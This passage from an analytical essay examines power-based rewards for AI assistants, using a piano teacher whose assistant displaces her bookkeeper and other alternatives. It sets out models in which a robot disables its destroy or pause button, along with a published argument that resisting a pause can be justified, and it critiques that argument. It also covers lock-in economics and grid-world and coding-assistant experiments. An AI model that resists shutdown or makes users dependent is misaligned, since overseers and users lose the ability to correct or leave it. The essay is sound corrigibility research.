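𝔼[−2^(−L(s′))] ≥ −2^(−ηP(s))/(1 − γ)

P(s) is everyone's combined power now, L(s′) is long-run power from the next state onward, and η is the exponent for unevenness over time. The right-hand side is the value of a future in which power stays at its current level forever. For the teacher alone, with exponents of 1, the average of 1/outcomes over the discounted future must not exceed its current value of 1/16 (0.0625).

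The constraint does badly in the example. If the assistant never fails, displacement is permissible, because 1/20 is below the limit of 1/16 (0.0625). If the assistant is absent for 1 per cent of the discounted future, keeping the alternatives gives 0.0631, which breaks the limit, while displacement gives 0.0595, which satisfies it. The constraint would then allow only displacement, the riskier course. At 2 per cent it would forbid both. Heitzig and Potham warn that constraints of this general kind may leave no permissible action.

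The comparison is flawed because the present level of 16 assumes a working assistant, while the forecast allows for breakdowns, so the forecast looks worse even if nothing is lost. Comparing displacement with the forecast for keeping the alternatives would fix this, but it would again allow displacement when the failure rate is below 1.4 per cent. A separate rule could forbid displacement at any failure rate by requiring that the teacher's power without the assistant not fall below its starting level of 8 outcomes. But someone would have to measure that level, and the teacher might reasonably want to give up an old skill.

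The benchmark also changes over time, because it is the teacher's present power. If the alternatives disappear and the assistant then breaks down, that power is zero bits, and a future in which it stays at zero satisfies the constraint.

### The pause button

Unlike the assistant discussed so far, the robot in Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 10 can influence whether it is stopped. A person has a pause button, which restarts the robot when pressed again, and a destroy button, which stops it permanently. The robot can disable either button. The person has y bits of power over the rest of life while the robot is running and a smaller amount, x, while it isn't. At each step they pause the robot, or leave it paused, with probability p, and destroy it with probability q.

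The proposition holds that for most values the robot will disable the destroy button but leave the pause button working, unless p, q or y − x is too large. A working button is itself a form of power, because it gives the person another choice. A pause also takes away the robot's help. For large x and y, the published condition for leaving the pause button on is approximately

pγ(y − x) < 1

The proof gives power in bits but seems to keep a formula from the 2025 version, which used the number of outcomes. It adds one bit for the choice of whether to pause. With exponents of 1, a state with y + 1 bits should then contribute −2^(−(y + 1)) to the robot's score, but the proof uses −1/(y + 1), which would be correct if y were a number of outcomes.

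The condition can be recalculated from the paper's own definitions, with exponents of 1. Let Y and X be the numbers of outcomes the person can reach with and without the assistant. A working pause button doubles both, since one extra bit means twice as many outcomes. In the discounted future, the assistant is paused for a share pγ of the time. Leaving the button on is better when

(1 − pγ)/(2Y) + pγ/(2X) < 1/Y

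Multiplying both sides by 2Y and rearranging gives

pγ(Y/X − 1) < 1

The general claim still holds, but the limit depends on a ratio of outcomes instead of a difference in bits, which can change the limit a great deal. Heitzig and Potham's simulation uses y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, and the pause button stays on while p is below about one in eleven. If x and y are in bits, the assistant multiplies the person's outcomes by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and under the recalculated condition the button stays on only while p is below about 0.1 per cent.

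Before displacement, the teacher's Y/X is 16/8, so the condition is pγ < 1, which always holds. After displacement, Y/X is 20, so the condition becomes 19pγ < 1 and the button stays on only if p is below about 5 per cent. A teacher who pauses her assistant one week in ten would keep her button before displacement but lose it afterwards.

These figures depend on how much the button is worth. The 2025 version added one outcome for it instead of one bit, which would put the limits at about 7 per cent before displacement and 0.5 per cent after. Doubling the exponent for uneven power over time, which makes an assistant more averse to risk, also makes it slower to displace the alternatives. Once they are gone, though, the higher exponent lowers the limit on p from about 5 per cent to 0.8 per cent, because each pause then counts as a greater loss.

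The next table extends the recalculation to an assistant that settles both questions together, with γ = 0.99 and no breakdowns. Each entry is the steady number of outcomes that would give the same score, including the choice the button adds.

| Alternatives | Pause button | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | On | 31.7 | 29.1 | 18.9 |
| Kept | Disabled | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Gone | On | 33.7 | 13.9 | 2.8 |
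| Gone | Disabled | 20 | 20 | 20 |

When pauses are very rare, the assistant does best by displacing the alternatives and leaving the off button working. From about 1.4 to 61 per cent, it does best by keeping both, because the alternatives are useful when the user switches it off. Above that range, it does best by removing the alternatives and disabling the button, because without interruptions the alternatives are no longer worth keeping.

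The destroy button is closer to someone leaving a product for good. On the same recalculation, with pauses very rare, before displacement the assistant leaves this button on only if the chance of its use is below about 0.17 per cent per step. Displacement lowers that limit about thirteenfold, to about 0.013 per cent.

### Might resisting a pause be right?

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot would sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They reply that it would refuse only when doing so increases aggregate human power as they measure it, so the refusal isn't clearly undesirable.

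This argument has some merit. A teacher who hits the pause button by accident on the night before a tax deadline may be glad if nothing happens. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes the related argument that the right response to a request to stop depends on the circumstances. For accidents, though, asking for confirmation is a milder remedy, which prevents most slips and leaves the button working. Heitzig and Potham show that their robot would sometimes ask people to confirm a command before carrying it out.

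The reply is weakest where the assistant created the dependence. The teacher pauses it one week in ten, both before and after it displaces her alternatives. The assistant starts refusing these pauses only because it has removed what she used to fall back on. By then a pause does harm her, but if that harm justifies the refusal, an assistant can gain the right to refuse by making her dependent.

The reply also leaves out the evidence that a request to stop provides. In Proposition 10, a pause has the same fixed probability whether the assistant is working well or badly. Thorstad, writing about catastrophic failures, argues that a human request to shut down is credible evidence that carrying on would do harm. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this idea. A robot can act without oversight, or it can propose an action and let a human switch it off. If the robot is uncertain what the human wants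 and the human is somewhat rational, the robot gains by leaving the switch usable, because the human will tend to stop harmful actions.

Heitzig and Potham's robot forms no beliefs about what people currently want, so it can't learn from a request in quite this way, but it could still learn that its own model of the world is wrong. Suppose the teacher's request indicates a probability m that the assistant is malfunctioning and leaves her only 4 outcomes instead of 16. Before displacement, stopping would leave her 8, a fraction of 1/8, where smaller is better. Carrying on gives an expected fraction of (1 − m)/16 + m/4, so stopping is better when m is above one third. After displacement, stopping leaves her 1 outcome, the least that the measure allows. Leaving aside the value of the button and any lasting damage, even certainty that the assistant was malfunctioning would not then make stopping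 score higher.

Yet a request from a dependent user should carry more weight than one from someone with plenty of alternatives. The teacher now has 19 of her 20 outcomes to lose, so she will probably press the button only for a serious reason, and her failure to press it is less reassuring. Conitzer notes that people may be tempted to keep enjoying a system's benefits when they ought to shut it down. The result in *The Off-Switch Game* depends on the human's decisions being informative, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this result weakens if the human is irrational or the agent overconfident. Dependence can also weaken it by discouraging people from using the switch.

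Making an assistant willing to stop would not by itself preserve the alternatives. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who train agents in small grid worlds to have no preference about how long they run, while collecting as many coins as they can in whatever time they get. Thorstad objects that such agents give up useful work that a longer run would allow. The approach would also fail to protect the teacher's alternatives if the reward counted only what she can do while the assistant is running. In a run of any length, 20 outcomes would then score higher than 16, so the assistant would displace her alternatives and stop when asked, leaving her with nothing to fall back on.

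Organisations can face the same difficulty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access needed to stop a system, yet find it hard to stop because no workable alternative remains. It recommends independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. For the teacher, that could mean keeping a copy of the accounts in a common format and occasionally doing them herself for a month. Such measures raise X in the recalculated pause condition. If she can still bring about at least half as many outcomes without the assistant as with it, the assistant has no reason to disable the pause button, however often she uses it.

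## What economics says about lock-in and driving out rivals

A company can charge customers more when they find it hard to leave, and more still when its rivals have closed. Economists have studied both situations for decades. Their models apply to the piano teacher to the extent that her assistant's reward, or its maker's income, works like a firm's profit.

### Bargains first, higher prices later

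Suppose two identical companies sell an invoicing assistant. Each spends $100 a year to serve a customer, the service is worth $250 a year to the teacher, and switching companies would cost her $30 in time and trouble. The numbers are invented, but the model is the simplest one in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the field by Farrell and Klemperer (2006).

In the second year, the company she didn't choose can't profitably charge less than $100. Switching to it would cost her another $30, so her current company can charge just under $130. Both companies foresee this $30 profit when they first compete for her business, and they bid the first-year price down to $70. Over two years she pays $200, which is what it costs to serve her.

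So lock-in alone doesn't make her poorer, because the companies pay her in advance for the power they will have over her later. This is true even if she doesn't foresee the higher price, as long as the companies do. The table gives the result for other switching costs, assuming no company charges less than zero.

| Switching cost | First-year price | Second-year price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
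| $30 | $70 | $130 | $200 |
| $80 | $20 | $180 | $200 |
| $130 | $0 | $230 | $230 |

In the last row, full compensation would mean paying her $30 to sign up, but such an offer attracts people who take the money and leave. An assistant that is already free to new users can't lower its price further without running into this problem. Companies may then compete for customers through advertising instead, and Farrell and Klemperer point out that this can leave customers worse off without making the companies any richer.

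The advance payment also covers only the switching cost that the companies expected. If the assistant later moves the teacher's accounts into its own format and raises her cost of leaving from $30 to $60, the assistant's company can charge her almost $160, and no earlier discount has made up for the extra $30. As Farrell and Klemperer note, a company can also exploit locked-in customers by letting quality fall. An assistant that charges nothing is more likely to get worse than to raise its price.

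Over a longer period, new competitors protect her surprisingly well. Suppose new companies can enter freely every year, and each customer has a 90 per cent chance of still needing the service the next year. Under Farrell and Klemperer's formula, newcomers pay $73 and existing customers pay $103. Existing customers pay $30 more than newcomers but only $3 more than the service costs, because a new company is always ready to take them for $73. If all the rivals disappeared and none replaced them, the price could rise to the $250 the service is worth to her. Displacement can therefore harm her much more than a switching cost does while competitors remain.

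### When lock-in raises prices and keeps rivals small

Companies often have to charge old and new customers the same price. A company with many locked-in customers then profits most by charging a high price and leaving new customers to its smaller rivals. In simple models this makes markets stable, since large market shares tend to shrink and small ones to grow. But if being larger lowers a company's costs, it can undercut its smaller rivals, and an early lead can grow until it drives them out.

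A rival that needs many customers at once is in a harder position. Suppose an established company spends $100 to serve each customer, and a new company could do it for $80, but only if it won the whole market. Half the customers are locked in, and moving would cost each of them $30. Including moving costs, the new company's service would cost an average of $95 a customer, so the change would still be worthwhile. But the established company can cut its price to $100. To win the locked-in half, the new company would then have to charge everybody less than $70, including the customers who have nothing to move. That is below its own cost of $80, so it stays out.

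Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices on balance. Klemperer (1987), *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, gives part of the reason in a model of two firms selling somewhat different products. Customers who look ahead know that a firm with a larger share will charge more later, so an early discount attracts fewer of them. *Bargains Followed by Bargains* finds that switching costs tend to lower prices when they are small or there are many firms, and to raise prices when they are large or there are few firms. An assistant that accumulated its user's data while its competitors closed would move its market toward large switching costs and few firms.

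### How large switching costs are

Economists usually can't observe a switching cost directly, so they infer it from the better offers that people turn down. Farrell and Klemperer report several such estimates. Shum used households' purchases of breakfast cereal to estimate that changing brands cost $3.43 on average, more than the price of any of the brands. Kim and colleagues used aggregate data on Norwegian bank loans to estimate a switching cost of 4.12 per cent of the loan, and found signs that smaller customers faced higher costs. Shy estimated from prices and market shares that switching bank accounts in Finland cost between 0 and 11 per cent of the average balance.

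The $3.43 figure for cereal must reflect habit, or a lasting taste for one brand that the method didn't capture, because a household that changes cereals has no data to move and nothing to learn. The same doubt applies to the other figures and to any estimate for assistants, since a user who stays may be locked in or may simply like the product. Telling the two apart takes detailed data on individuals. Moshkin and Shachar, using a panel of television viewers, classed 72 per cent as behaving as if the obstacle was changing channels and 28 per cent as if it was finding out what else was on.

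These studies also mostly assume that people choose without thinking about the future, although the theory is largely about what happens later. They show that people will give up money to stay with what they have, even when leaving looks easy, but their figures can't be applied to AI assistants.

### Who does the moving, and what stays behind

AI might make it cheap to switch suppliers. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that when a task's result can be measured, AI is driving the task's cost toward zero. Much of the work of switching fits that description, including exporting records, filling in forms, cancelling the old contract and learning to use the new software. If the teacher's AI assistant can move her accounts to another package overnight, the $30 switching cost that protected the old supplier falls to almost nothing, and so does the supplier's margin.

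But this applies only to the services that the assistant deals with for the teacher. She may be able to change her bank, accounts package and phone company with a one-sentence request, yet find it harder than ever to change the assistant that does this for her.

*The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) claims that an assistant that remembers its user creates stronger lock-in than earlier software did, because users who leave lose its accumulated understanding of their habits and aims as well as their files. Brcic had begun to prefer the assistant with the longest shared history for difficult tasks, and expects the assistant's value to grow faster than the history itself. Brcic takes this expectation from two rules of thumb about networks, under which a network's value rises with the number of possible connections between members or the number of possible groups of members.

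It is doubtful that the borrowed rule applies to an assistant's memory. If value rose with the number of pairs, doubling the assistant's store of facts would make it about four times as useful, but most pairs of facts about a piano teacher, her thirty pupils and her tax return are unrelated. An assistant may learn most of what it needs within a few months, after which another year of memories adds little and a competitor could catch up just as quickly. *The Memory Wars* offers no data on this, but it suggests three measurements: how much productivity a user loses on switching, how long the new assistant takes to perform as well as the old one, and whether users stay longer when an assistant has memory.

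Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, trace the problem to an imbalance between what the company and the user can remember. Both sides were present at every conversation, but only the company can retrieve all of them, and it can choose which to bring up. In one of their examples, a customer disputes a decision and the provider quotes archived conversations that the customer has no comparable record of. Drawing on Emerson's account of power, they argue that the imbalance exists even if the company never abuses it. They propose that people would feel its effects less if they could see and delete what the system holds, and that legal rights to move and erase data would limit the wider harm. They offer these as propositions to be tested, but don't test them in the paper.

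A right to move the data would remove only part of the switching cost. An exported file or a memory-import tool, which some companies offer, can carry over the pupils' names and the date of the tax return, but not the teacher's experience of when the assistant gets things wrong. Catalini and colleagues argue that as doing tasks becomes cheap, checking them becomes the scarce resource, because it takes human time. After two years the teacher knows which of her assistant's answers she can accept without checking, and with a new assistant she would have to start again. Economists have long observed something similar with goods whose quality buyers learn only by use, where people stay with a brand they know even though another may be better.

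People who multi-home, meaning they use two competing products, can switch between them without further learning once they know both. This advantage fades with assistants, though, because the one a person uses less gradually loses track of her affairs as its information goes out of date.

Whether AI raises or lowers switching costs therefore depends on the product. There is a strong case that it lowers them for ordinary software and services that people use through an assistant. It plausibly raises the cost of switching from one assistant to another, but by an unknown amount.

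### How a firm drives rivals out

Lock-in leaves competitors in business. Foreclosure is conduct that keeps them from the customers or inputs they need to survive. Economists disagreed for decades about whether foreclosure could ever be profitable.

The simplest method is to raise rivals' costs. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) summarises Salop and Scheffman's version, in which a dominant firm does something that raises its own costs a little and its rivals' costs a lot. The rivals have to charge more, customers switch to the dominant firm, and it gains if the extra demand is worth more than the extra cost. For example, it might buy more than it needs of a scarce material that its rivals' production method depends on.

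For an assistant, the scarce material could be access to the teacher's records. Suppose her bookkeeper charges $300 a quarter, and the assistant starts storing the accounts in a format that takes the bookkeeper an extra $100 worth of time to convert. The bookkeeper now has to charge $400. If the change cost the assistant's maker $5 a customer, the maker has spent $5 to raise a rival's price by $100.

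Another method is tying, in which a firm with a monopoly in one product sells it only to people who also buy a second product from the firm, one that other firms make too. From the 1950s, lawyers and economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that this gains the monopolist nothing. *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) quotes Posner's example of a computer that uses punched cards. A customer will pay up to $1 for a calculation that needs one second of machine time and ten cards. Cards sell for a cent each, so the computer's owner can charge 90 cents for the machine time and let the customer buy the cards anywhere. If the owner instead makes the customer buy its own cards at 10 cents each, the cards use up the whole dollar and the owner can charge nothing for the machine time. It then earns 90 cents after the cost of the cards, the same as before.

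The arithmetic is right, but it depends on card makers staying in business however few cards they sell. Whinston drops that assumption. Suppose firms in the second market have fixed costs, such as a factory or a team of programmers, and the monopolist commits to selling only the bundle, perhaps by building the two products into one. It then earns nothing on its monopoly product unless it sells the other one with it, so it competes harder for every sale in the second market. The rival loses customers, and if its remaining sales don't cover its fixed costs, it leaves and the monopolist can raise prices.

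In Whinston's basic model, tying works only if the firm commits to it, because a firm that could unbundle the products at any time would gain nothing by tying them. Product design is one way to commit, and an assistant with its own built-in calendar, mail and accounts may be an example. Tying also fails if many of the rival's customers don't much want the monopoly product, since they have little reason to buy the bundle.

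Whinston agrees with the Chicago argument in one important case, when nobody can use the second product without the monopoly product. The monopolist then wants the second market to be as competitive as possible, because good, cheap cards make the computer worth more. The argument fails if the monopoly product has an inferior substitute or the second product has a separate use. The teacher's paper diary is an inferior substitute for the assistant, and her bookkeeper can work for people who have no assistant.

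### Contracts that cost nothing to sign

Exclusive contracts are the clearest example of why scale matters. In the example by Rasmusen and colleagues, there are 100 customers, and a new rival needs 15 of them to cover its costs. The existing firm asks each customer to promise not to buy from anyone else. Once 86 have signed, only 14 are free, and the rival stays away. A customer who expects everyone else to sign loses nothing by signing too, since one refusal wouldn't bring the rival in. Everyone may therefore sign without being paid to, even though they would all have been better off if they had all refused.

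The Chicago reply was that customers would demand compensation and the firm couldn't afford it. Suppose a monopoly costs each customer $14 and earns the firm $10 per customer. The loss is larger than the gain because high prices prevent some purchases that would have benefited both sides. If a single refusal would bring in a rival, each customer would demand $14 and the firm would give up.

Rasmusen and colleagues show what changes when the firm needs 90 signatures out of 100 and approaches customers one at a time. Paying all 90 would cost $1,260, more than the $1,000 that the monopoly is worth. But suppose the firm has already paid 70 customers $980 in total, which it can't recover. The last 20 signatures it needs would cost $280, and the 30 customers still unsigned are worth $300 to it, so it would go ahead. The next ten customers can see that if they refuse, the firm will pay the last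 20 and succeed anyway, so they sign without being paid. The same reasoning then applies to those after them and, once everyone sees that the firm will succeed, to the first 70 as well.

The result depends on buyers being unable to coordinate. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) recreated the situation in a laboratory and found that letting buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely when the seller had to offer everyone the same terms. When buyers could talk but the seller could offer them different terms, exclusion became more likely. This is worrying because assistants deal with each user separately and can easily offer each one something different.

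According to Simpson and Wickelgren (2007), in *Naked Exclusion, Efficient Breach, and Downstream Competition*, the result also breaks down when the buyers are final consumers who can break the contract and pay damages, but exclusion can succeed when the buyers are businesses that compete with each other. The teacher buys for a business and competes with other piano teachers, so she may be in the second group. Segal and Whinston reworked the theory and confirmed its main conclusions, but in a reply, *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) concede that the three most important US Supreme Court decisions on exclusive dealing don't fit its assumptions. The theory proves that such exclusion is possible, but in 2000 they were still waiting for evidence that it happens.

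### The bookkeeper's last clients

A human helper also needs a minimum number of customers, and can lose them without any contract. Suppose the teacher's bookkeeper has 20 clients who each pay $1,200 a year, and needs 15 of them, or $18,000 a year, to stay in business. An assistant would save each client $100 a year. Each client also values having the bookkeeper available, in case the assistant fails, at $300 a year.

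Five clients can leave without harming anyone, but the practice closes if a sixth does. A client who knew they would be the sixth would stay, because leaving would save them $100 and lose them something worth $300. But clients rarely know how many others have left. A client who puts the chance of being the sixth at one in ten expects to lose $30 and save $100, so they leave. If all 20 reason this way, the bookkeeper closes and each client ends up $200 a year worse off than if they had all stayed, even though nobody forced the bookkeeper out and each client's decision was sensible.

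An assistant that fully accounted for its own possible failure would still advise its user to leave, because it would value the bookkeeper at $300 and estimate the same one-in-ten chance. The hedges that Heitzig and Potham propose against breakdown would not prevent this if each assistant looked after one user. An objective covering all 20 clients could, because the total loss would be $6,000 a year, and a one-in-ten chance of that is $600, which is more than the $100 saving.

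The closure isn't always a mistake. If the clients valued the bookkeeper as a fallback at only $50 a year, they would be right to let the practice go, just as most people were right to stop paying for typists. The example also treats the figure of 15 clients as fixed, but AI may lower it. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to let one person work on the scale of a traditional start-up, so a bookkeeper with good tools might manage on five clients' fees while doing other work. They also describe an opposing force, the "missing junior loop". People become experts by doing routine work, so automating that work cuts off the supply of future experts, and a bookkeeper who survives with fewer clients might still have no successor.

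### Whether an assistant resembles a firm

A firm profits through the price it charges, but an assistant in training sets no price and can't spend its reward. Economic models of foreclosure, in which a firm shuts rivals out of a market, therefore apply to the assistant only if something in its reward works as profit does for a firm.

If the reward counts everything the teacher can do by any route, the Chicago argument applies with some force. A good bookkeeper increases what she can do and so raises the assistant's score, just as cheap cards raise the value of the computer. The exceptions come from the measure itself, such as its penalty for unpredictable helpers. But if the reward comes from a log that records only what passes through the assistant, the assistant is like a firm that earns money only on its own sales, and it gains from handling a larger share of her work even if she gains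 nothing.

The reward closest to profit is one for the gap between the teacher's power with the assistant and her power without it. In the two-year example, the company earned $30 in the second year because the teacher would have lost $30 by leaving, which is her dependence measured in money instead of bits. When competing companies have the same costs and rivals sell at cost, the margin on a locked-in customer equals what the customer would lose by switching. Such a reward is still hypothetical, but a company that sells an assistant to locked-in users earns something very similar.

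The maker's income may therefore matter more than the assistant's training reward. The maker decides which file formats the assistant uses, whether users can take its memory with them, and which trained version to release. If it releases the version whose users cancel least, it may select for dependence even though dependence was never part of the training reward. This is an inference from the economic models, and people also keep subscriptions because the service is good.

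The assistant's motive and its maker's sometimes conflict. An extra $30 a year on the bill leaves the teacher $30 less for other things. If the score for her power counted money, an assistant rewarded on that score would have a reason to help her find a cheaper competitor, which its maker wouldn't want. The motives are more likely to align on a spare route that adds nothing to the score, such as the paper diary, because the maker gains when she stops using it and the assistant loses nothing.

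Companies that sell invoicing assistants and expect to profit from lock-in compete for customers beforehand, giving back some of that profit as discounts. Training lacks this safeguard. An assistant that raises its reward by weakening the user's alternatives gives nothing back, because no other assistant competed with it for the chance to do so.

Makers can also have good commercial reasons to let people leave. Farrell and Klemperer describe companies that license a second supplier so that buyers who fear later exploitation will sign up, and others that make their products work together because customers will pay more for the combination. A maker that sells to cautious businesses might attract them by making it easy to leave. This reason is weaker for a free assistant aimed at people who don't think about leaving until they want to.

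### Displacement that nobody seeks

The teacher could still lose her alternatives even if no reward favoured that outcome and no company planned it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could push people out of most of their roles in the economy, culture and government by being more competitive, without any AI systems coordinating to gain power. Companies that keep people closely involved would lose to those that don't. Training a person takes years, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. The paper expects the same to happen in companionship, which would include the friend the teacher used to ring for advice.

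They also argue that people stop investing in a human skill when they expect machines to take over the task, even if the machines can't do it yet. A human alternative can therefore disappear while it is still better than the assistant. This makes the bookkeeper's position worse than the earlier arithmetic suggested. A school-leaver who expects software to do the accounts in ten years won't train as a bookkeeper now. Firms won't pay for the training either, and the resulting shortage gives clients another reason to adopt the software.

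Kulveit and colleagues support this more with reasoning than with measurement, and the long-run figures they cite can be read as evidence against it. Labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, despite repeated waves of automation. They answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into harder ones, whereas AI may be able to do the harder ones too. If they are right, changing how an assistant is rewarded would remove only one cause of displacement. A fall in the number of bookkeepers, even one that began when assistants arrived, would then be weak evidence that any assistant's reward had caused it.

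## Experiments on AI agents and models

An experiment could show whether an assistant's reward leads it to displace human helpers such as bookkeepers, because a researcher can change the reward and hold everything else constant. No published experiment seems to have given an assistant rivals it could displace. The closest is a study by Yang and colleagues in which an assistant's help to its user can disempower a bystander.

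### A bystander in the way

The user and the bystander share a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. Each plans a path to a goal square, scores a point on arrival and then gets a new goal. A box in the way stops them. The assistant can move the boxes, and it learns by trial and error which moves raise its reward. Each episode lasts 50 steps. The reward depends only on the user.

The measure of harm, D, is the bystander's effective empowerment with a random assistant minus their effective empowerment with the trained one, summed over an episode with later steps weighted less. If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

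Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when this happens. Some moves leave the user with more empowerment, and the bystander with less, than a random assistant's moves would. If the trained assistant makes such moves more often than the random one, and the losses exceed whatever the bystander gains in other ways, D is positive. For example, four extra moves that each take at least half a bit from the bystander take at least 2 bits in total, so the bystander ends up worse off unless other changes give back that much. The theorem does little more than add up losses and gains, and the sum is slightly imprecise. The loss from each move already includes its later effects, so adding up successive moves can count the same loss twice, and the allowance for gains has to be large enough to cover the error. The theorem also can't be used to predict how often training will produce such moves.

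The experiment used 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and tested two rewards in each. One reward was the user's empowerment. The other rewarded the assistant for helping with the goal it inferred the user had. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the inferred goal |
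|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The empowerment reward did much less harm in the bottom two rows, but the two rewards don't differ reliably in the top two. Harm also did not rise steadily with the assistant's ability. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user, and so gets in the bystander's way less often. The rates count every layout with a loss, whether slight or total.

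In runs examined from the layouts with the largest losses, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them shoved some toward the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it. An assistant that could also pull boxes used them to build a narrow gap and stood in it, though not in every training run. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The assistant that could freeze people kept freezing the bystander for moving while the user was nearby.

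It was mainly the assistant that inferred goals that froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress. The empowerment score already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so stopping the movement does little to raise it.

The published algorithm calculates that score by taking each action open to the user, having everyone move at random for the rest of a three-step horizon, and measuring how much the first action reveals about where the user ends up. "Everyone" appears to include the assistant. If so, the assistant gets credit for how it leaves the boxes arranged but not for what it would do next if the user needed it. This is closer to measuring the piano teacher's power without her assistant than with it. Such a score gives an assistant no reason to become indispensable, and a designer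 worried about displacement might choose it for that reason. The experiment then also lacks the first condition of the suspected failure, which is a reward measured while the assistant is doing its job.

### From bystanders to helpers

The result with the box in the corner applies best to AI assistants. The assistant had nothing against the bystander and didn't cause the problem, but its reward left the bystander out, so it gained nothing from a small effort to help. An assistant that never gets round to answering the bookkeeper's questions would be neglecting the bookkeeper in the same way.

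But unlike the bookkeeper, who is useful to the teacher, the bystander is no use to the user. If the user needed a key that only the bystander could fetch, freeing the bystander would raise the user's score, provided the help arrived within three steps. The experiment therefore shows what happens to people who don't contribute to the reward, whereas the worry about helpers concerns people who do contribute but whose contribution the assistant could replace.

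The bystander also never adapts. It keeps walking toward a blocked square, whereas a bookkeeper who was losing work would take on other clients, which makes the loss harder to reverse, or call the teacher to complain, which might prevent it. The baseline is an assistant that acts at random, moving boxes around and, in the last condition, possibly freezing people for no reason. A bystander can therefore do better than under the baseline and still be worse off than with no assistant. For the bookkeeper, the relevant comparison is with the time before the assistant arrived.

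As a remedy, Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant equally for the user's empowerment and the bystander's. They tested this in 110 further layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment alone disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and did not change it significantly in the others. It also raised bystanders' scores and lowered users' scores. The assistant would also need information about what each bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic as the number of bystanders grows. Neither the joint reward nor Heitzig and Potham's sum over everyone affected would keep a bookkeeper from leaving for better clients.

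### Opening a door and stepping aside

In the 2025 version of their work, Heitzig and Potham put a simulated person behind a locked door that only their robot could open. The robot's reward was the person's power, with every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, each from a different random start, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside to let the person pass.

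This is the behaviour that Du and colleagues had hoped for, and it is evidence against the idea that a power-based reward naturally produces an assistant that blocks the person's way. An unlocked door also stays useful if the robot breaks down. But the grid gave the robot no way to make itself needed for longer. Suppose it could either unlock the door for good or hold it open each time the person came by. If the reward were calculated as though the robot would always be there, the two options would score equally, as long as the person got through just as easily. The grid also had no second helper and no other tool for opening the door.

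A pencil-and-paper example in the same work is less reassuring. A robot opens a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls some part of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels a person can read. The robot gives the person those switches and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would delay the next box. The person gains power with every box, but the robot gains more. A bookkeeping assistant that delivered the finished accounts but kept its working in a form only it could read would do much the same.

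### A programming assistant that stops early

Ellis and colleagues tested their assistant on real people. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable stretches of a program. To find a stretch, it cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely each next piece of text was. It multiplies these probabilities and ends the stretch when the product falls below a threshold.

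Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.41. With a threshold of 0.80, close to the one used in simulations, the assistant writes the first three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer. The reasoning is that predictable text carries little information about where the program is going, so the programmer loses no influence by letting the assistant write it. The method is meant for programs written by people, but in these experiments another language model wrote the training solutions.

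In the study, eighteen programmers each worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant was trained with Empower, using a much looser threshold of about 0.06. The other was the same model without that training, limited to short suggestions.

| | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
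| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

When asked which assistant they would enjoy using more, 78 per cent of participants chose Empower, the empowerment-inspired one. The figures imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and about 21 from the other assistant. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, Empower wrote less than half as much of the participants' code as the other assistant did. People liked Empower better because it took over less of the work, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the worry that assistants become indispensable by displacing other help.

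The programmers' preference is weak evidence of what they could do without the assistant, though. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* points out that people can still feel in control while their real influence shrinks, because the feeling mostly depends on whether events match what they expected.

The method also ignores long-term effects, because its formal score is effective empowerment with the discount factor γ set to 0, which excludes everything after the programmer's next piece of text. Any benefit to the assistant from displacing other helpers would come later, for example when a colleague whom the programmer stopped consulting in March is unavailable in June. An assistant trained this way can't learn to bring about that outcome or to prevent it. Participants spent only fifteen minutes with each assistant, which was too short to show either effect. They worked unaided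 only at the beginning, so the study has no withdrawal test. Giving them a new problem at the end, with no assistant, would have provided a small one.

Ellis and colleagues expect the idea to extend to assistants that notice when a person would predictably do something and do it for them. The teacher's quarterly email to her bookkeeper might be one such action. An assistant that copies what she would have done sends the email, and the bookkeeper keeps the work. If training rewarded results instead of copying, the assistant might do the books itself.

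### Loyalty to the maker

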